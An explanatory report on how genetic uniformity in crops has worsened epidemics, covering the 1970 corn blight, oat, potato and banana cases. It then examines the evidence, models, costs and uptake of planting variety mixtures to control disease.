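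Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had Texas cytoplasm. The crop was also fairly uniform in its other genes. Figures reproduced in the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) show that hybrids made from six inbred lines covered at least 71% of the corn area in 1969, although 197 publicly released lines existed.

However, resistance to the blight depended on the cytoplasm. In *Influence of different maize genotypes and cytoplasms on resistance to Drechslera maydis*, Colless (1975) grew 24 inbreds and hybrids in Australia, each with both types of cytoplasm. All of them were susceptible with Texas cytoplasm and resistant with normal cytoplasm. Planting all 197 lines in equal amounts would therefore have helped little if companies had put Texas cytoplasm in every line.

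### The toxin and the protein

Before 1969, southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States. Then a new race of the fungus that causes it appeared, called race T. (A race is a strain that can attack some varieties of a crop but not others.) Unlike the older race O, race T makes a poison called T-toxin. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* attributes all of race T's extra severity to about a million additional letters of DNA, which include the genes for making the toxin.

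T-toxin acts on URF13, a protein in the inner membrane of the mitochondria. Only corn with Texas cytoplasm has this protein. Its gene arose when pieces of other mitochondrial genes joined by accident, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*. When the toxin binds, the protein forms pores in the membrane, and the mitochondria leak and stop supplying energy. Comstock found in *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi* that seedlings with Texas cytoplasm were at least 80 times as sensitive to the toxin as seedlings with normal cytoplasm. The 17 Texas-cytoplasm lines in the test did not differ detectably from one another.

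URF13 also causes the male sterility, though biologists have not worked out exactly how. Seed companies therefore could not breed out the weakness without losing the sterility, which saved them labour.

### Were there warnings?

Breeders in the Philippines saw the problem first. Two of them reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus had ravaged some of their hybrids as early as 1957, according to Doyle's *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (2001), a reprinted chapter of a 1985 book. The hybrids came from American inbred lines with Texas cytoplasm. A Philippine master's thesis, Villareal's *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot* (1963), had the suspected cause in its title.

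Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid seed company, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no such difference between the cytoplasms in the United States, and suggested that conditions in the Philippines had weakened the plants. In 1963, A. L. Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, had exposed the inbred lines that failed in the Philippines, with both types of cytoplasm, to the fungus. He found no difference, but the fungus he used was not race T. He did not publish the result.

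Another warning came from a different disease, yellow leaf blight. Seed producers in Wisconsin noticed that it badly damaged their female plants, which had Texas cytoplasm, but barely harmed the males beside them. Researchers there planted inbreds that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas type were susceptible, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025).

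Race T probably reached Midwestern seed farms in 1968, when a few of them reported an unfamiliar ear rot. Hooker's group isolated it from an Illinois field by September 1969 and identified it as a new race early in 1970. That spring, Hooker warned that the country's varied hybrids shared one cytoplasm, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. Companies had already grown the seed for that year's crop. Even specialists worried about uniformity had not focused on corn. Browning's *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops* (December 1969) warned against planting a single type of resistance over wide areas, but also described corn as notably free of extensive epidemics.

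*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful advance, though textbooks often present it as a blunder by breeders and seed companies. The paper's view seems fair to the people involved. In almost every crop disease then known, genes in the nucleus determined whether a plant was resistant, and Hooker did at least check.

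Evidence about the fungi makes the epidemic look less like a freak event. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found the genes for T-toxin in ancestral species of fungus, so the toxin is probably ancient. They also point out that the yellow leaf blight fungus, which makes a similar toxin and attacks the same corn, appeared at about the same time. It is less surprising that two fungi became able to exploit the same weakness within a few years of each other when tens of millions of acres had that weakness, because any strain that could exploit it had an enormous supply of food.

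### The 1970 season

Observers first reported the blight in southern Florida in February 1970. By 18 June it covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi. Wind carried the spores north, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, and sometimes destroyed a whole stand of corn in that time.

Warm, wet weather helped the blight in much of the South and the eastern Corn Belt in 1970, while drought held it back in the western Corn Belt. Schenck and Stelter, in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight Development Relative to Temperature, Moisture, and Fungicide Applications*, found that the disease became severe in Florida after several consecutive nights that stayed at 20°C or above, with fully saturated air for at least six hours.

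The loss is usually estimated at 15% of the national crop, or about $1 billion at the time. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts that at $6 billion or more in 2015 money. Bauer compares the original forecast of 4.8 billion bushels with a harvest about 700 million bushels smaller, and states that drought caused some of the shortfall. Good weather raised yields in the northern states, however, and may have hidden some of the damage. AgWeb puts the loss at 25%, while Doyle gives both 15% and 1.02 billion bushels, which would be 21% of the forecast. The 15% figure fits the harvest data better, but no estimate cleanly separates the effects of the blight from those of the drought.

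Losses also varied widely around the national average. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and some farmers lost nearly everything. If the blight caused the whole 15% loss and 85% of the crop was susceptible, the susceptible fields lost about 18% on average. Most of the exposed corn therefore survived, even though nearly all of it had the same flaw. The beta-factor model, in which a common cause disables every exposed system, would have predicted far greater losses.

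### Why the recovery was fast

Seed companies already had a resistant plant because the labour-saving method required one. A male-sterile line cannot reproduce by itself, so breeders had to keep a fertile version with normal cytoplasm to pollinate it. To replace the vulnerable crop, the companies mainly had to multiply this older seed.

Companies grew extra seed in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina over the winter, but by spring 1971 they had enough new resistant seed for only about 23% of the crop. They sent much of it to the South, hoping to keep the disease from spreading north, and sold susceptible seed in cooler and drier states. Many Midwestern farmers got blends that were supposedly half resistant and half susceptible. Some growers paid two or three times the normal price on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload of resistant seed.

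The blight returned in 1971 but did little damage, and corn yields were the highest on record. Bauer credits the weather more than the new seed. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus. In late August about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage still had slight or mild infection, so a warm, wet summer could have brought a second bad year. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and seed companies went back to detasseling.

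Despite the American experience, South African breeders withdrew Texas cytoplasm only after their own outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

The corn crop recovered after a faulty component was removed, and it did not have to become more varied in any other way. The scientists who investigated the epidemic worried about the uniformity that remained. Their report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, published by the National Academy of Sciences in 1972, described America's corn plants as having become, in one sense, "as alike as identical twins". The scientists also looked for the same danger in other crops. In 1969, two varieties of pea covered 96% of the pea area, four varieties of potato covered 72% of the potato area, and nine varieties of wheat covered half the wheat area. The report attributed this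 uniformity to economic and legal pressures and recommended a broader genetic base.

These figures are only a rough guide to risk. The National Research Council wrote two decades later that uniformity does not by itself make a crop vulnerable, and that very different plants can share one fatal trait. For example, a count of corn varieties would not have shown that many of them shared the Texas cytoplasm.

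### The oat gene that protected against one disease and invited another

American oat growers had a similar disaster in the 1940s, but breeders had introduced the shared gene to prevent disease. Early in the decade, a race of crown rust, a fungus that attacks oat leaves, caused severe epidemics. Breeders responded with a resistance gene called Pc2 from Victoria, an oat variety introduced from South America in 1927. *Breeding oat for resistance to the crown rust pathogen Puccinia coronata* lists Tama, Vicland, Vikota and Cedar among the new varieties that carried Pc2.

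Then a blight almost unknown before 1944 began to attack these varieties. In 1946 Iowa had good enough weather for a record oat crop but got only an average one. Murphy (1946) reported in *That New Oat Disease* that some fields lost half their yield. In 1947 the blight cut the state's crop by 32%, according to *Bipolaris victoriae (Victoria blight of oats)*.

The blight probably exploited the plant's own defence. Plants often stop a rust by killing the infected cells, because rusts can feed only on living tissue. The Victoria blight fungus benefits from dead tissue, and it makes a toxin, victorin, that triggers the same kind of cell death. *Death Be Not Proud* reports that victorin acts through a resistance protein called LOV1 in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists use in experiments. *Arabidopsis* plants without LOV1 do not get the disease. Pc2 probably has the same role in oats,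 according to *A chromosome-level, fully phased genome assembly of the oat crown rust fungus* (Henningsen, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022).

If so, growers could use Pc2 against crown rust only by exposing their oats to the blight. Using it in only half of the country's oats would have limited the blight but left the other half open to crown rust. Growers who later abandoned Pc2 needed another source of rust resistance, and many turned to varieties descended from an Australian oat called Bond. Rust races that could overcome the Bond resistance spread along with these varieties, and by 1953 the resistance was almost worthless. A specialist writing in Oat News (1950) had urged each state to grow several varieties that were not closely related.

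### Was uniformity to blame for the Irish famine?

The Irish potato famine of the 1840s is probably the most famous example of the dangers of monoculture, but not a very clear one. Ireland's poor depended heavily on one variety, the Lumper. Growers plant potatoes from tubers or pieces of them, so the Lumpers in different fields were genetic copies. Late blight destroyed roughly a third of the Irish crop when it arrived in 1845, and most of the crop in 1846. About a million people died in the famine.

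However, the pathogen was new to Europe, so European farmers had never had reason to select potatoes that could resist it. Other Irish varieties failed too, although the Lumper was among the worst affected. In 1845 the blight destroyed a larger share of the potatoes in Belgium and the Netherlands, which did not depend on the Lumper, than in Ireland. So a wider mix of the potatoes then available would probably have reduced the losses only a little. Even with modern varieties, two-variety mixtures reduced late blight by an average of only about 6% to 10% in trials (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021, *Optimizing Plant Disease Management in Agricultural Ecosystems Through Rational In-Crop Diversification*).

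Dependence on the potato itself was a bigger problem. Around three million Irish people ate little else, and when it failed they could not afford other food. The corn blight of 1970 destroyed more calories than the Irish famine did, according to Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*. No famine followed, because Americans ate many other things, had surplus corn in storage and could feed other grains to their livestock. Doyle quotes the biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, who thought a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

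### Two bananas

Growers propagate export bananas from shoots or cultured tissue, so plants of the same variety are nearly identical throughout their genomes. Until the 1950s the main export variety was Gros Michel. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus, destroyed Gros Michel plantations across Central America during the first half of the twentieth century. The fungus can survive in soil for decades and fungicides do not control it, so companies kept clearing new land until that became too expensive.

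The banana industry then switched to Cavendish, which resists the races of the fungus that had killed Gros Michel. Cavendish fruit bruises more easily, so exporters had to start packing it in boxes instead of shipping whole stems. By the end of the 1960s, Cavendish had largely taken over the export trade. The industry had replaced one clone with another, and Cavendish now makes up nearly all banana exports and about half of world production.

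A newer strain, tropical race 4, kills Cavendish as well. It spread through plantations in South-East Asia from the 1990s and reached Africa by 2013 and Colombia by 2019, followed by Peru and Venezuela. The Cavendish trade continues, and growers slow the strain's spread by isolating infected farms and cleaning boots and machinery. Some Asian growers plant Cavendish selections that tolerate the fungus better. In 2024 Australian regulators approved a genetically modified Cavendish with strong resistance, though its developers had no immediate plans to sell it. No resistant substitute yet matches ordinary Cavendish in yield, shipping and acceptance by shoppers.

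### When would more variety have helped?

The four crops had different things in common, and their growers had different ways out.

| Crop | What the plants shared | The disease | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1970 | One mitochondrial gene | A new race of a familiar fungus | The same lines with normal cytoplasm, in about two years |
| Oats, 1940s | One resistance gene | A fungus almost unknown until 1944 | Other varieties, whose rust resistance soon failed |
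| Potatoes, 1840s | Little resistance in any variety | A pathogen new to Europe | No good one for decades |
| Bananas | Nearly the whole genome | Successive strains of a soil fungus | Cavendish for Gros Michel, but no full substitute for Cavendish |

Genetic diversity would have helped most with corn, because equally productive resistant plants already existed. If only half the crop had carried Texas cytoplasm, and the susceptible fields had still lost 18%, the national loss would have been about 9% instead of 15%. It might have been even smaller, since fewer infected plants would have released fewer spores.

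Genetic diversity helps much less against a pathogen that no available plant can resist. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a fungus from abroad virtually destroyed the species. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual. More often, related varieties rely on the same resistance gene, and a pathogen evolves to overcome it.

In those cases uniformity can make an epidemic more likely as well as larger. The earlier example of 100 deployers assumed that each had a 1% yearly risk, however many of them shared a component. That assumption fails for crop diseases because a race that can attack the most common variety has more plants to live on than one that can attack only a rare variety. It therefore spreads further, as the rust races that overcame Bond's resistance did. An accidental software fault does not become more likely when more deployers share a component,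 but an attack might, because an attacker can choose to study a widely used product.

Growers also need a replacement before the disease reaches them. Race T travelled on the wind from Florida to Minnesota in about six months, much faster than anyone could produce new seed. Only the weather and existing stocks of corn with normal cytoplasm kept the damage to one bad year. Tropical race 4 moves mostly in soil and planting material, and took decades to spread from Asia to South America. Banana breeders have had far more warning than the corn companies did, but they have no equivalent of normal-cytoplasm corn to go back to.

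## How well does planting a mix of varieties control disease?

Growers can plant a mixture of two or more varieties of a crop in the same field instead of replacing a vulnerable variety after an epidemic. The aim is to prevent any single race of a disease from attacking every plant. In experiments, mixtures have roughly halved disease on average, but results range from almost complete control to more disease than in a field of a single variety.

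### Resistance genes and pathogen races

Many resistance genes let a plant detect one particular molecule that a pathogen makes and stop the infection. A race of the pathogen in which that molecule is missing or altered escapes detection and can infect the plant. Plant pathologists call this a gene-for-gene relation because each resistance gene in the plant corresponds to one gene in the pathogen.

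A single resistance gene of this kind can fail completely once a race of the pathogen escapes it. Researchers have identified 22 such genes in wheat that protect against Septoria leaf blotch, a fungal disease, and the fungus has already overcome several (Ababa, 2023, *Biology, taxonomy, genetics, and management of Zymoseptoria tritici*). Traditional varieties can carry a wider range of defences. Gladieux, Fairhead and colleagues found extensive, ancient diversity in the immune receptors of old rice varieties from Yunnan, in south-west China (2024, *Extensive immune receptor repertoire diversity in disease-resistant rice landraces*). They suggest that such diversity may explain why traditional farming systems suffer less disease.

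*Host mixtures for plant disease control* (Clin, Grognard and colleagues, 2022) considers three varieties that each carry a different resistance gene. Of the seven races that can infect at least one of these varieties, three can infect only one, three can infect two, and one can infect all three. Four of the seven can therefore infect every plant in a field of one variety, but only one can infect every plant in a mixture of all three.

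### How a mixture slows disease

Most of the benefit probably comes from having fewer susceptible neighbours. Most spores from an infected plant land nearby, and in a mixture many of the nearby plants resist that race of the pathogen. Mundt, a plant pathologist, writes in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) that researchers seem to agree that this dilution is important. The leaves of resistant plants also catch spores that could otherwise reach susceptible plants behind them.

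Failed infections can also protect plants. When a spore lands on a plant that its race cannot infect, the plant detects it and strengthens its defences, which then offer some protection even against races that could normally infect the plant. This is called immune priming. Clin and colleagues cite an early study in which priming lasted 20 days and later ones in which it lasted for weeks or months. A uniform field benefits little from priming, because the races that thrive there are the ones its plants cannot detect.

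### A simple model of spread

Suppose each infection in a uniform field causes three more. If 100 plants are infected at the start, the fifth generation will contain 100 × 3⁵, or 24,300, new infections (ignoring the shortage of healthy plants that would eventually slow the spread). Now suppose the field contains four equally common varieties, and each race of the pathogen can attack only one of them. Three quarters of the spores that would have caused an infection land on resistant plants, so each infection causes only 3 × ¼, or 0.75, more. The fifth generation contains about 24 new infections, and the epidemic dies out. The same calculation applies to each race separately, so the mixture works even if all four are present.

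The number of new infections that each infection causes is proportional to the share of susceptible plants, so each halving of that share reduces the epidemic's exponential growth rate by the same amount. K. J. Leonard derived this relationship in 1969, and Mundt reports that experiments have confirmed it for several leaf diseases of cereals.

The model assumes that spores land on plants at random, but many fall back onto the plant that produced them, which is certain to be susceptible. If half of the three new infections would be on the same plant, each infection causes 1.5 on that plant and 1.5 × ¼ on others. The total is about 1.9, so the epidemic grows. In this example, the mixture stops the epidemic only if less than a ninth of the three would be on the original plant. Large plants catch more of their own spores, so they should benefit less from mixing.

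The same calculation shows that a mix of varieties helps much more when they grow close enough for spores to spread easily between them. If a farmer plants the four varieties in four separate fields, and 90% of new infections stay within the same field, each infection still causes almost 2.8 new ones.

The other weak assumption is that each race can attack only one variety. A race that can attack two of the four causes 1.5 new infections per infection, and one that can attack all four spreads as if the field were uniform. However, the changes that let a race escape detection may also make it reproduce less well. Clin and colleagues represent this with a cost, c, for each variety a race can attack. If an infection would cause R new ones without any such cost, a race that can attack k of n varieties causes

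kR(1 − c)ᵏ/n

The table applies this formula to the four-variety field, with R at 3.

| Varieties the race can attack | No cost | 10% cost | 30% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Two | 1.50 | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| Three | 2.25 | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| Four | 3.00 | 1.97 | 0.72 |

No race can sustain an epidemic if the fitness penalty is 30%, but at 10% every race that attacks two or more varieties can, and the farmer would need 11 varieties to stop them all. Clin and colleagues cite measurements of such penalties in many pathogens, but Mundt doubts that farm pathogens consistently incur them.

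Priming can reduce the number of varieties needed. In one of Clin and colleagues' examples, with R at 20 and a cost of 50%, keeping the disease below 10% of plants took nine varieties without priming and five with it. With only two varieties, priming reduced the share of infected plants from 80% to 40%. The model describes a crop that farmers replant all year round, and it treats each plant as a single unit, so it leaves out repeated infection of the same plant.

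### Rice in Yunnan

The best-known trial of a mixture took place in Yunnan. Many farmers there grew sticky rice, which is valuable but susceptible to blast, the main fungal disease of rice. For the trial, farmers planted rows of it among rows of resistant hybrid rice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, report that the trial included every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. Mundt, who worked on the study, gives the areas as 812 and 3,342 hectares.

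In the mixed fields, blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe and their yield was 89% higher than in control plots of a single variety. Farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the second year, according to ECHOcommunity, a site for agricultural development workers. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, reports that mixed planting later spread to other Chinese provinces.

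Both percentages describe only the susceptible rice. They overstate the benefit to the whole field, because the hybrid rice would have had little blast anyway. Less disease may not explain all of the extra yield, since Zhu and colleagues suggested that the tall glutinous plants also got more light when they stood among shorter ones. Zhu and colleagues also identified some other combinations of varieties that did not control blast.

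The mixtures may have been more effective than the trial showed, because the control plots were in districts where the surrounding fields were planted with mixtures. Those plots probably received fewer spores than they would have in an ordinary rice-growing area. Overall, the trial is strong evidence that a well-chosen mixture can protect a susceptible variety on working farms.

### Barley in East Germany

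East Germany, whose brewers needed spring barley, used mixtures on a much larger scale to protect the crop from powdery mildew. By the late 1970s, the mildew was overcoming the resistance of new varieties faster and faster. The country relied almost entirely on two groups of varieties, and all the varieties in each group had the same resistance. The yield barley could achieve in field trials fell from 8.1 tonnes per hectare in 1979 to 7.4 in 1981.

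Skadow and Zimmermann describe the response in *Krankheiten und ihre Bekämpfung* (1987), an issue of the country's plant-protection journal. After research that began in 1980, farmers planted mixtures on 135,000 hectares in 1985, a third of the spring barley area. The share rose to 46% in 1986, and they expected about 60% in 1987. According to figures from the plant pathologist Martin Wolfe, cited by Mundt, the share reached 92% by 1990, and mildew severity fell from 50% to 10% over the decade.

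Other factors besides mixtures could also have reduced mildew in those years. In 1982 the country approved Salome, a variety with a resistance called mlo, and breeders then put it in all four main mixtures. Fritsche, who analysed mildew races from 1978 to 1988, found none that could overcome mlo, so a fifth or a quarter of the plants in each of these mixtures were protected from all known races. Many farmers also sprayed fungicide at the first sign of mildew, whether they grew a mixture or not. The fall from 50% to 10% is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of mixing varieties from the effects of mlo and fungicide.

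Controlled trials are better evidence that mixing itself helped. Skadow and Zimmermann reproduce results that Wolfe published in 1981 for four mixtures of three barley varieties each.

| | Leaf area with mildew | Yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Varieties grown alone, no fungicide | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| Varieties grown alone, with fungicide | 9.2% | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, no fungicide | 9.9% | 5.1 |
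| Mixtures, with fungicide | 4.1% | 5.2 |

Mixing the varieties did about as much good as spraying them. Also spraying the mixtures halved the remaining mildew but added little yield, and Wolfe concluded that the extra spraying was not worth the money. In Denmark, *Sortsblandinger af vårbyg 1983* (Welling, Houmøller and Olsen) reported 50% to 70% less mildew in a mixture of four barley varieties than the average for the same varieties grown alone. *Recent developments in using variety mixtures to control powdery mildew of barley* (Wolfe, 1991) reports a long-term trial in which mixtures kept their yield advantage even as mildew races able to attack more than one of the varieties became more common.

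### What the trials show on average

Famous successes may be unusual, so the average across many trials is a better guide. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies containing 2,004 measurements of how genetic diversity affected parasites, a term they also use for disease organisms. The studies included experiments on crops and on other hosts, such as water fleas and bees, as well as surveys of wild populations.

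| | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 51% fewer parasites in diverse populations | 42% to 58% |
| Experiments on other hosts | 18% fewer | 1% to 32% |
| Wild populations | Correlation of −0.03 between diversity and parasites | −0.21 to 0.15 |

The crop figure gives more weight to studies that reported many experiments. When Gibson and Nguyen averaged by study instead, the reduction was 42%.

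They think crops did better mainly because researchers knew how resistant each variety was. Researchers had this information in 54 of the 55 crop studies but lacked it in 22 of the 25 experiments on other plant and animal hosts. The effect was also larger in mixtures with unequal amounts of each variety, more than half of which contained extra seed of the resistant varieties. Some of the 51% therefore probably comes from planting more resistant plants, which a farmer could do without mixing varieties.

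The weak overall effect in wild populations combines opposing results. Some surveys found far fewer parasites in diverse populations, and others found far more. Gibson and Nguyen attribute this to wild hosts' ability to evolve. If a parasite mostly attacks the most common family line, rarer lines become more common, and the populations with the most parasites may become the most diverse. If something other than parasites determines diversity, the usual protective effect should appear. For example, a few founders determined the diversity of deer mice on islands in Lake Michigan, and the less diverse populations had more parasitic worms.

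The island surveys as a group support this explanation, with an average correlation of −0.46. But an explanation that allows for both positive and negative correlations is hard to refute. The wild surveys also covered different species from the experiments, which might explain some of the contrast. Gibson and Nguyen recommend studying the same hosts in the wild and in experiments, which researchers have rarely done.

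Estimates for single diseases are often lower than the crop average. Gibson and Nguyen cite an analysis of 11 studies of stripe rust in wheat, which found that mixtures reduced the disease by 28% on average, though some had more rust than the varieties grown alone. Three other analyses, covering a wider range of crops, found that mixtures raised yield by about 2% to 4% on average, and by more where disease was common. Yield rises by much less than disease falls because disease usually destroys only part of the crop. For example, if disease would have destroyed 5% of the harvest, a mixture that halves the damage raises yield by 2.6%.

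### Less disease than what?

These percentages depend heavily on what researchers compare the mixture with. Suppose disease covers 40% of the leaf area of one variety and 4% of another, for an average of 22%. A mixture with 11% covered has half the average disease, but nearly three times as much as the more resistant variety grown alone. A farmer who could sell either variety would do better to plant only the resistant one, at least while its resistance lasts. The Yunnan farmers had a reason to mix varieties because they wanted the susceptible rice.

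In potato trials, Wang and colleagues mixed two varieties in nine different proportions and compared disease in each mixture with the weighted average for the same varieties grown alone. By their fitted curves, the percentage reduction would be largest with 61% of the more susceptible variety in the mixture, but disease would be lowest with only 31%.

A stricter comparison is with the varieties that farmers already grow. In an analysis of 221 trials, mixtures had 9% less disease than the most widely grown varieties. *Modelling the effectiveness of Integrated Pest Management strategies* (Vincent, Hill and Parnell, 2025) used this result to estimate yields in a model of Septoria in British wheat. In the model, a field with no control measures produced 90.0% of a healthy crop's yield, compared with 90.8% for a field planted with a mixture and 94.6% for a field sown a week later.

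The model assumes the 9% reduction, so it does not test whether mixtures reduce disease. It shows how little a reduction of that size is worth when disease takes only a tenth of the crop. Ababa, by contrast, calls mixing resistant and susceptible wheat the most effective strategy against the same disease. Both could be right, because a mixture may protect susceptible plants well and still offer little to a farmer who already grows resistant ones.

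### When do mixtures work best?

Mixtures are most promising against specialised pathogens, whose races can each attack only some of the varieties. If every race can attack every variety equally well, a plant in a mixture has the same share of susceptible neighbours as one in a uniform field. Mundt notes that mixtures sometimes help against unspecialised diseases too, perhaps because they change the conditions around the plants. But the largest reductions above are for rice blast and barley mildew, which both have specialised races. The potato blight in Wang and colleagues' trials varied widely in how many resistance genes it could overcome, which may be why mixtures of two varieties had so little effect.

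The varieties also have to differ in their resistance, and varieties with different names may not, as with the corn hybrids of 1970. Two of the East German mixtures, Cemi and Demi, each contained four varieties and shared only two. But a list of resistance genes by Skadow and Zimmermann shows that both mixtures relied on essentially the same four sources of resistance. The two researchers warned that large regions were becoming genetically uniform in their resistance, even though each field contained several varieties.

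Adding more varieties to a mixture reduces disease further, though each one adds less than the last. Wang and colleagues tested 25 mixtures of two to six potato varieties and found that the reduction in disease rose with the logarithm of the number of varieties. Mixtures of two varieties tended to reduce disease more when the varieties differed more in resistance.

Mixtures also seem to work better over large areas than in small trial plots. Spores from neighbouring plots can drift into a small mixed plot and hide its benefit. Another possible reason, according to Mundt, is that epidemics may speed up as they spread, because some spores rise above the crop and travel on the wind. Suppose the distance an epidemic has covered grows by 20% a day in a uniform crop and 10% a day in a mixture. Starting from one metre, it will reach about 6 metres in the uniform crop and 3 metres in the mixture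 after ten days. After 30 days, it will reach about 240 metres and 17 metres. A plot a few metres wide could show only the small, early difference.

The evidence from farms fits this prediction but does not test it well. Mildew in East Germany declined as mixtures spread, but so much else changed that the size of the planted area may not explain the decline. The Yunnan trial covered whole townships but did not compare them with isolated mixed fields.

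## What does crop diversity cost, and what do growers do instead?

Mixtures of crop varieties usually reduce disease, but Xu (2012), in *Super-races are not likely to dominate a fungal population*, observed that few farmers used them, particularly in developed countries. The varieties may need different care, and many buyers want a uniform product. Farmers can protect a crop in other ways, and which works best depends largely on the pathogen.

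### What a mixture costs

Labarthe, Coléno and colleagues interviewed 44 people in the French wheat and Danish barley industries for *Diffusion des mélanges variétaux pour la production de blé* (2018). French millers paid a premium of €3 to €6 a tonne for pure lots of the varieties they recommended. At the average French yield of 7.9 tonnes per hectare, that is worth €24 to €47 a hectare. Part of the premium compensates farmers for the lower yields of good bread varieties, so a farmer who gives it up loses less than the full amount.

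Millers want single-variety lots because they blend varieties themselves to keep their flour consistent. They took only 11% of the French crop, but they paid the most, so the large grain merchants organised their silos to suit them. Exporters took 57% and did not object to mixtures, since a 30,000-tonne ship contains many varieties anyway.

Uneven ripening can leave some of the grain damp when the rest is ready to harvest. Denmark limits this problem through its rules for mixtures that companies sell. The three or four varieties must ripen within five days of each other, differ by less than 15 cm in straw length, and each yield at least 95% of the mixture's average. Officials check these figures on paper and require no field trials, so approval is cheap.

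In France in 2018, companies could not legally sell ready-mixed wheat seed, so farmers had to mix their own. Seed companies also have only a few weeks between harvest and sowing to clean, treat and certify wheat seed, and mixing would add a step that requires equipment most of them lack. Labarthe and colleagues knew of no estimate of the extra cost.

Choosing which varieties to mix is also hard, because a list of 20 allows 4,845 mixtures of four, far too many to test. In the wheat trials that *Mix and manage* reports, mixing changed yields without fungicide by anywhere from a 24% loss to a 27% gain, with an average gain of 2%. Only the 24% loss was statistically significant, so much of this range may be chance, but a farmer can't count on getting the average.

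Mixing also dilutes the best variety. If one variety yields 8 tonnes per hectare and three others yield 7.6, an equal mixture of the four would average 7.7. Mixtures typically add 2% to 4%, which would raise the yield to between 7.85 and 8.01 tonnes, at best about the same as planting only the best variety. But farmers rarely know in advance which variety will do best in a given year, and a mixture protects them against choosing badly.

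### The benefit to neighbours

A farmer who plants a mixture pays all of these costs but receives only part of the benefit. Fewer spores leave the field, so neighbours have less disease too. If the mixture helps a resistance gene stay effective for longer, everyone who grows a variety with that gene benefits.

Suppose a mixture costs a farmer €30 a hectare and reduces disease losses by €20 for the farmer and €15 for the neighbours. The community is €5 better off, but the farmer is €10 worse off and has no reason to plant it. Farmers who decide separately will therefore plant fewer mixtures than would be best for them as a group.

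Vincent and colleagues found a similar incentive in their model of Septoria in British wheat. Some farmers sprayed fungicide, while others used a package of variety mixtures, later sowing, buried crop residue and a biological treatment. When the package was highly effective, yields rose on both kinds of farm as more farmers adopted it. When it was moderately effective and the fungicide was at full strength, farmers who sprayed always had slightly higher yields, so each farmer had a reason to spray and let others adopt the package.

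The effects were tiny, though, and the advantage of spraying never exceeded half a percentage point of yield. When the package was weak, wider adoption reduced everyone's yields because fewer farmers were spraying. The model also doesn't separate the effect of mixtures from that of the other three measures, so it illustrates the incentive but doesn't show that the incentive matters much for mixtures.

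### How much land do mixtures cover?

French farmers have taken up mixtures quickly despite the millers' objections. Mixtures covered 4.8% of the country's wheat area in 2017 (Labarthe and colleagues) and 18.5% in 2024 (Enjalbert, Gawinowski and colleagues, *Mélanges de variétés de blé*, 2025). In some departments the share reached 40%.

In surveys, farmers' main reasons for growing mixtures were easier management and lower risk. The first is surprising, because researchers usually count extra management as a drawback of mixtures. Management may be easier because a farmer who sows the same mixture everywhere no longer has to match varieties to fields. Lower risk fits French trials, in which mixtures had more stable yields than single varieties. But Enjalbert and colleagues note that nobody has shown that mixtures have reduced pesticide use.

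In Denmark, mixtures declined before they spread again. Commercially sold mixtures covered 9.7% of the barley area in 1996 and 2.5% in 2015, while the number of approved mixtures fell from 43 to 8. People in the industry told Labarthe and colleagues that cooperatives had supported mixtures when barley was very susceptible to fungal disease, then lost interest once breeders produced more resistant varieties. Maltsters also disliked mixtures because malting requires all the grain to germinate at the same time.

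Winter wheat has fewer such obstacles because 90% of the Danish crop is animal feed, mainly for pigs. Nearly 20% of Danish growers were sowing mixtures of it, according to Akkerwijzer's *Bijna twintig procent Deense telers zaait mix van wintertarwe rassen*. The share is probably higher, since many growers mix their own uncertified seed. Enjalbert and colleagues cite an informal estimate of 40% from Mogens Hovmøller, a rust specialist at Aarhus University. Buyers of bread wheat and malting barley still refuse mixtures, so the market for a crop seems to affect whether growers sow mixtures at least as much as disease does.

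### Boom and bust

Farmers who don't plant mixtures usually rely on breeders to replace resistant varieties as they fail. Xu describes this as a cycle of boom and bust. Breeders release a variety with a new resistance gene, and farmers plant it widely because it stays healthy. Then a race of the pathogen that can infect the variety spreads, and its resistance fails.

The bust can come quickly. Even if only one spore in a million can infect the new variety, that race of the pathogen can grow a millionfold in six generations if each infection causes ten more.

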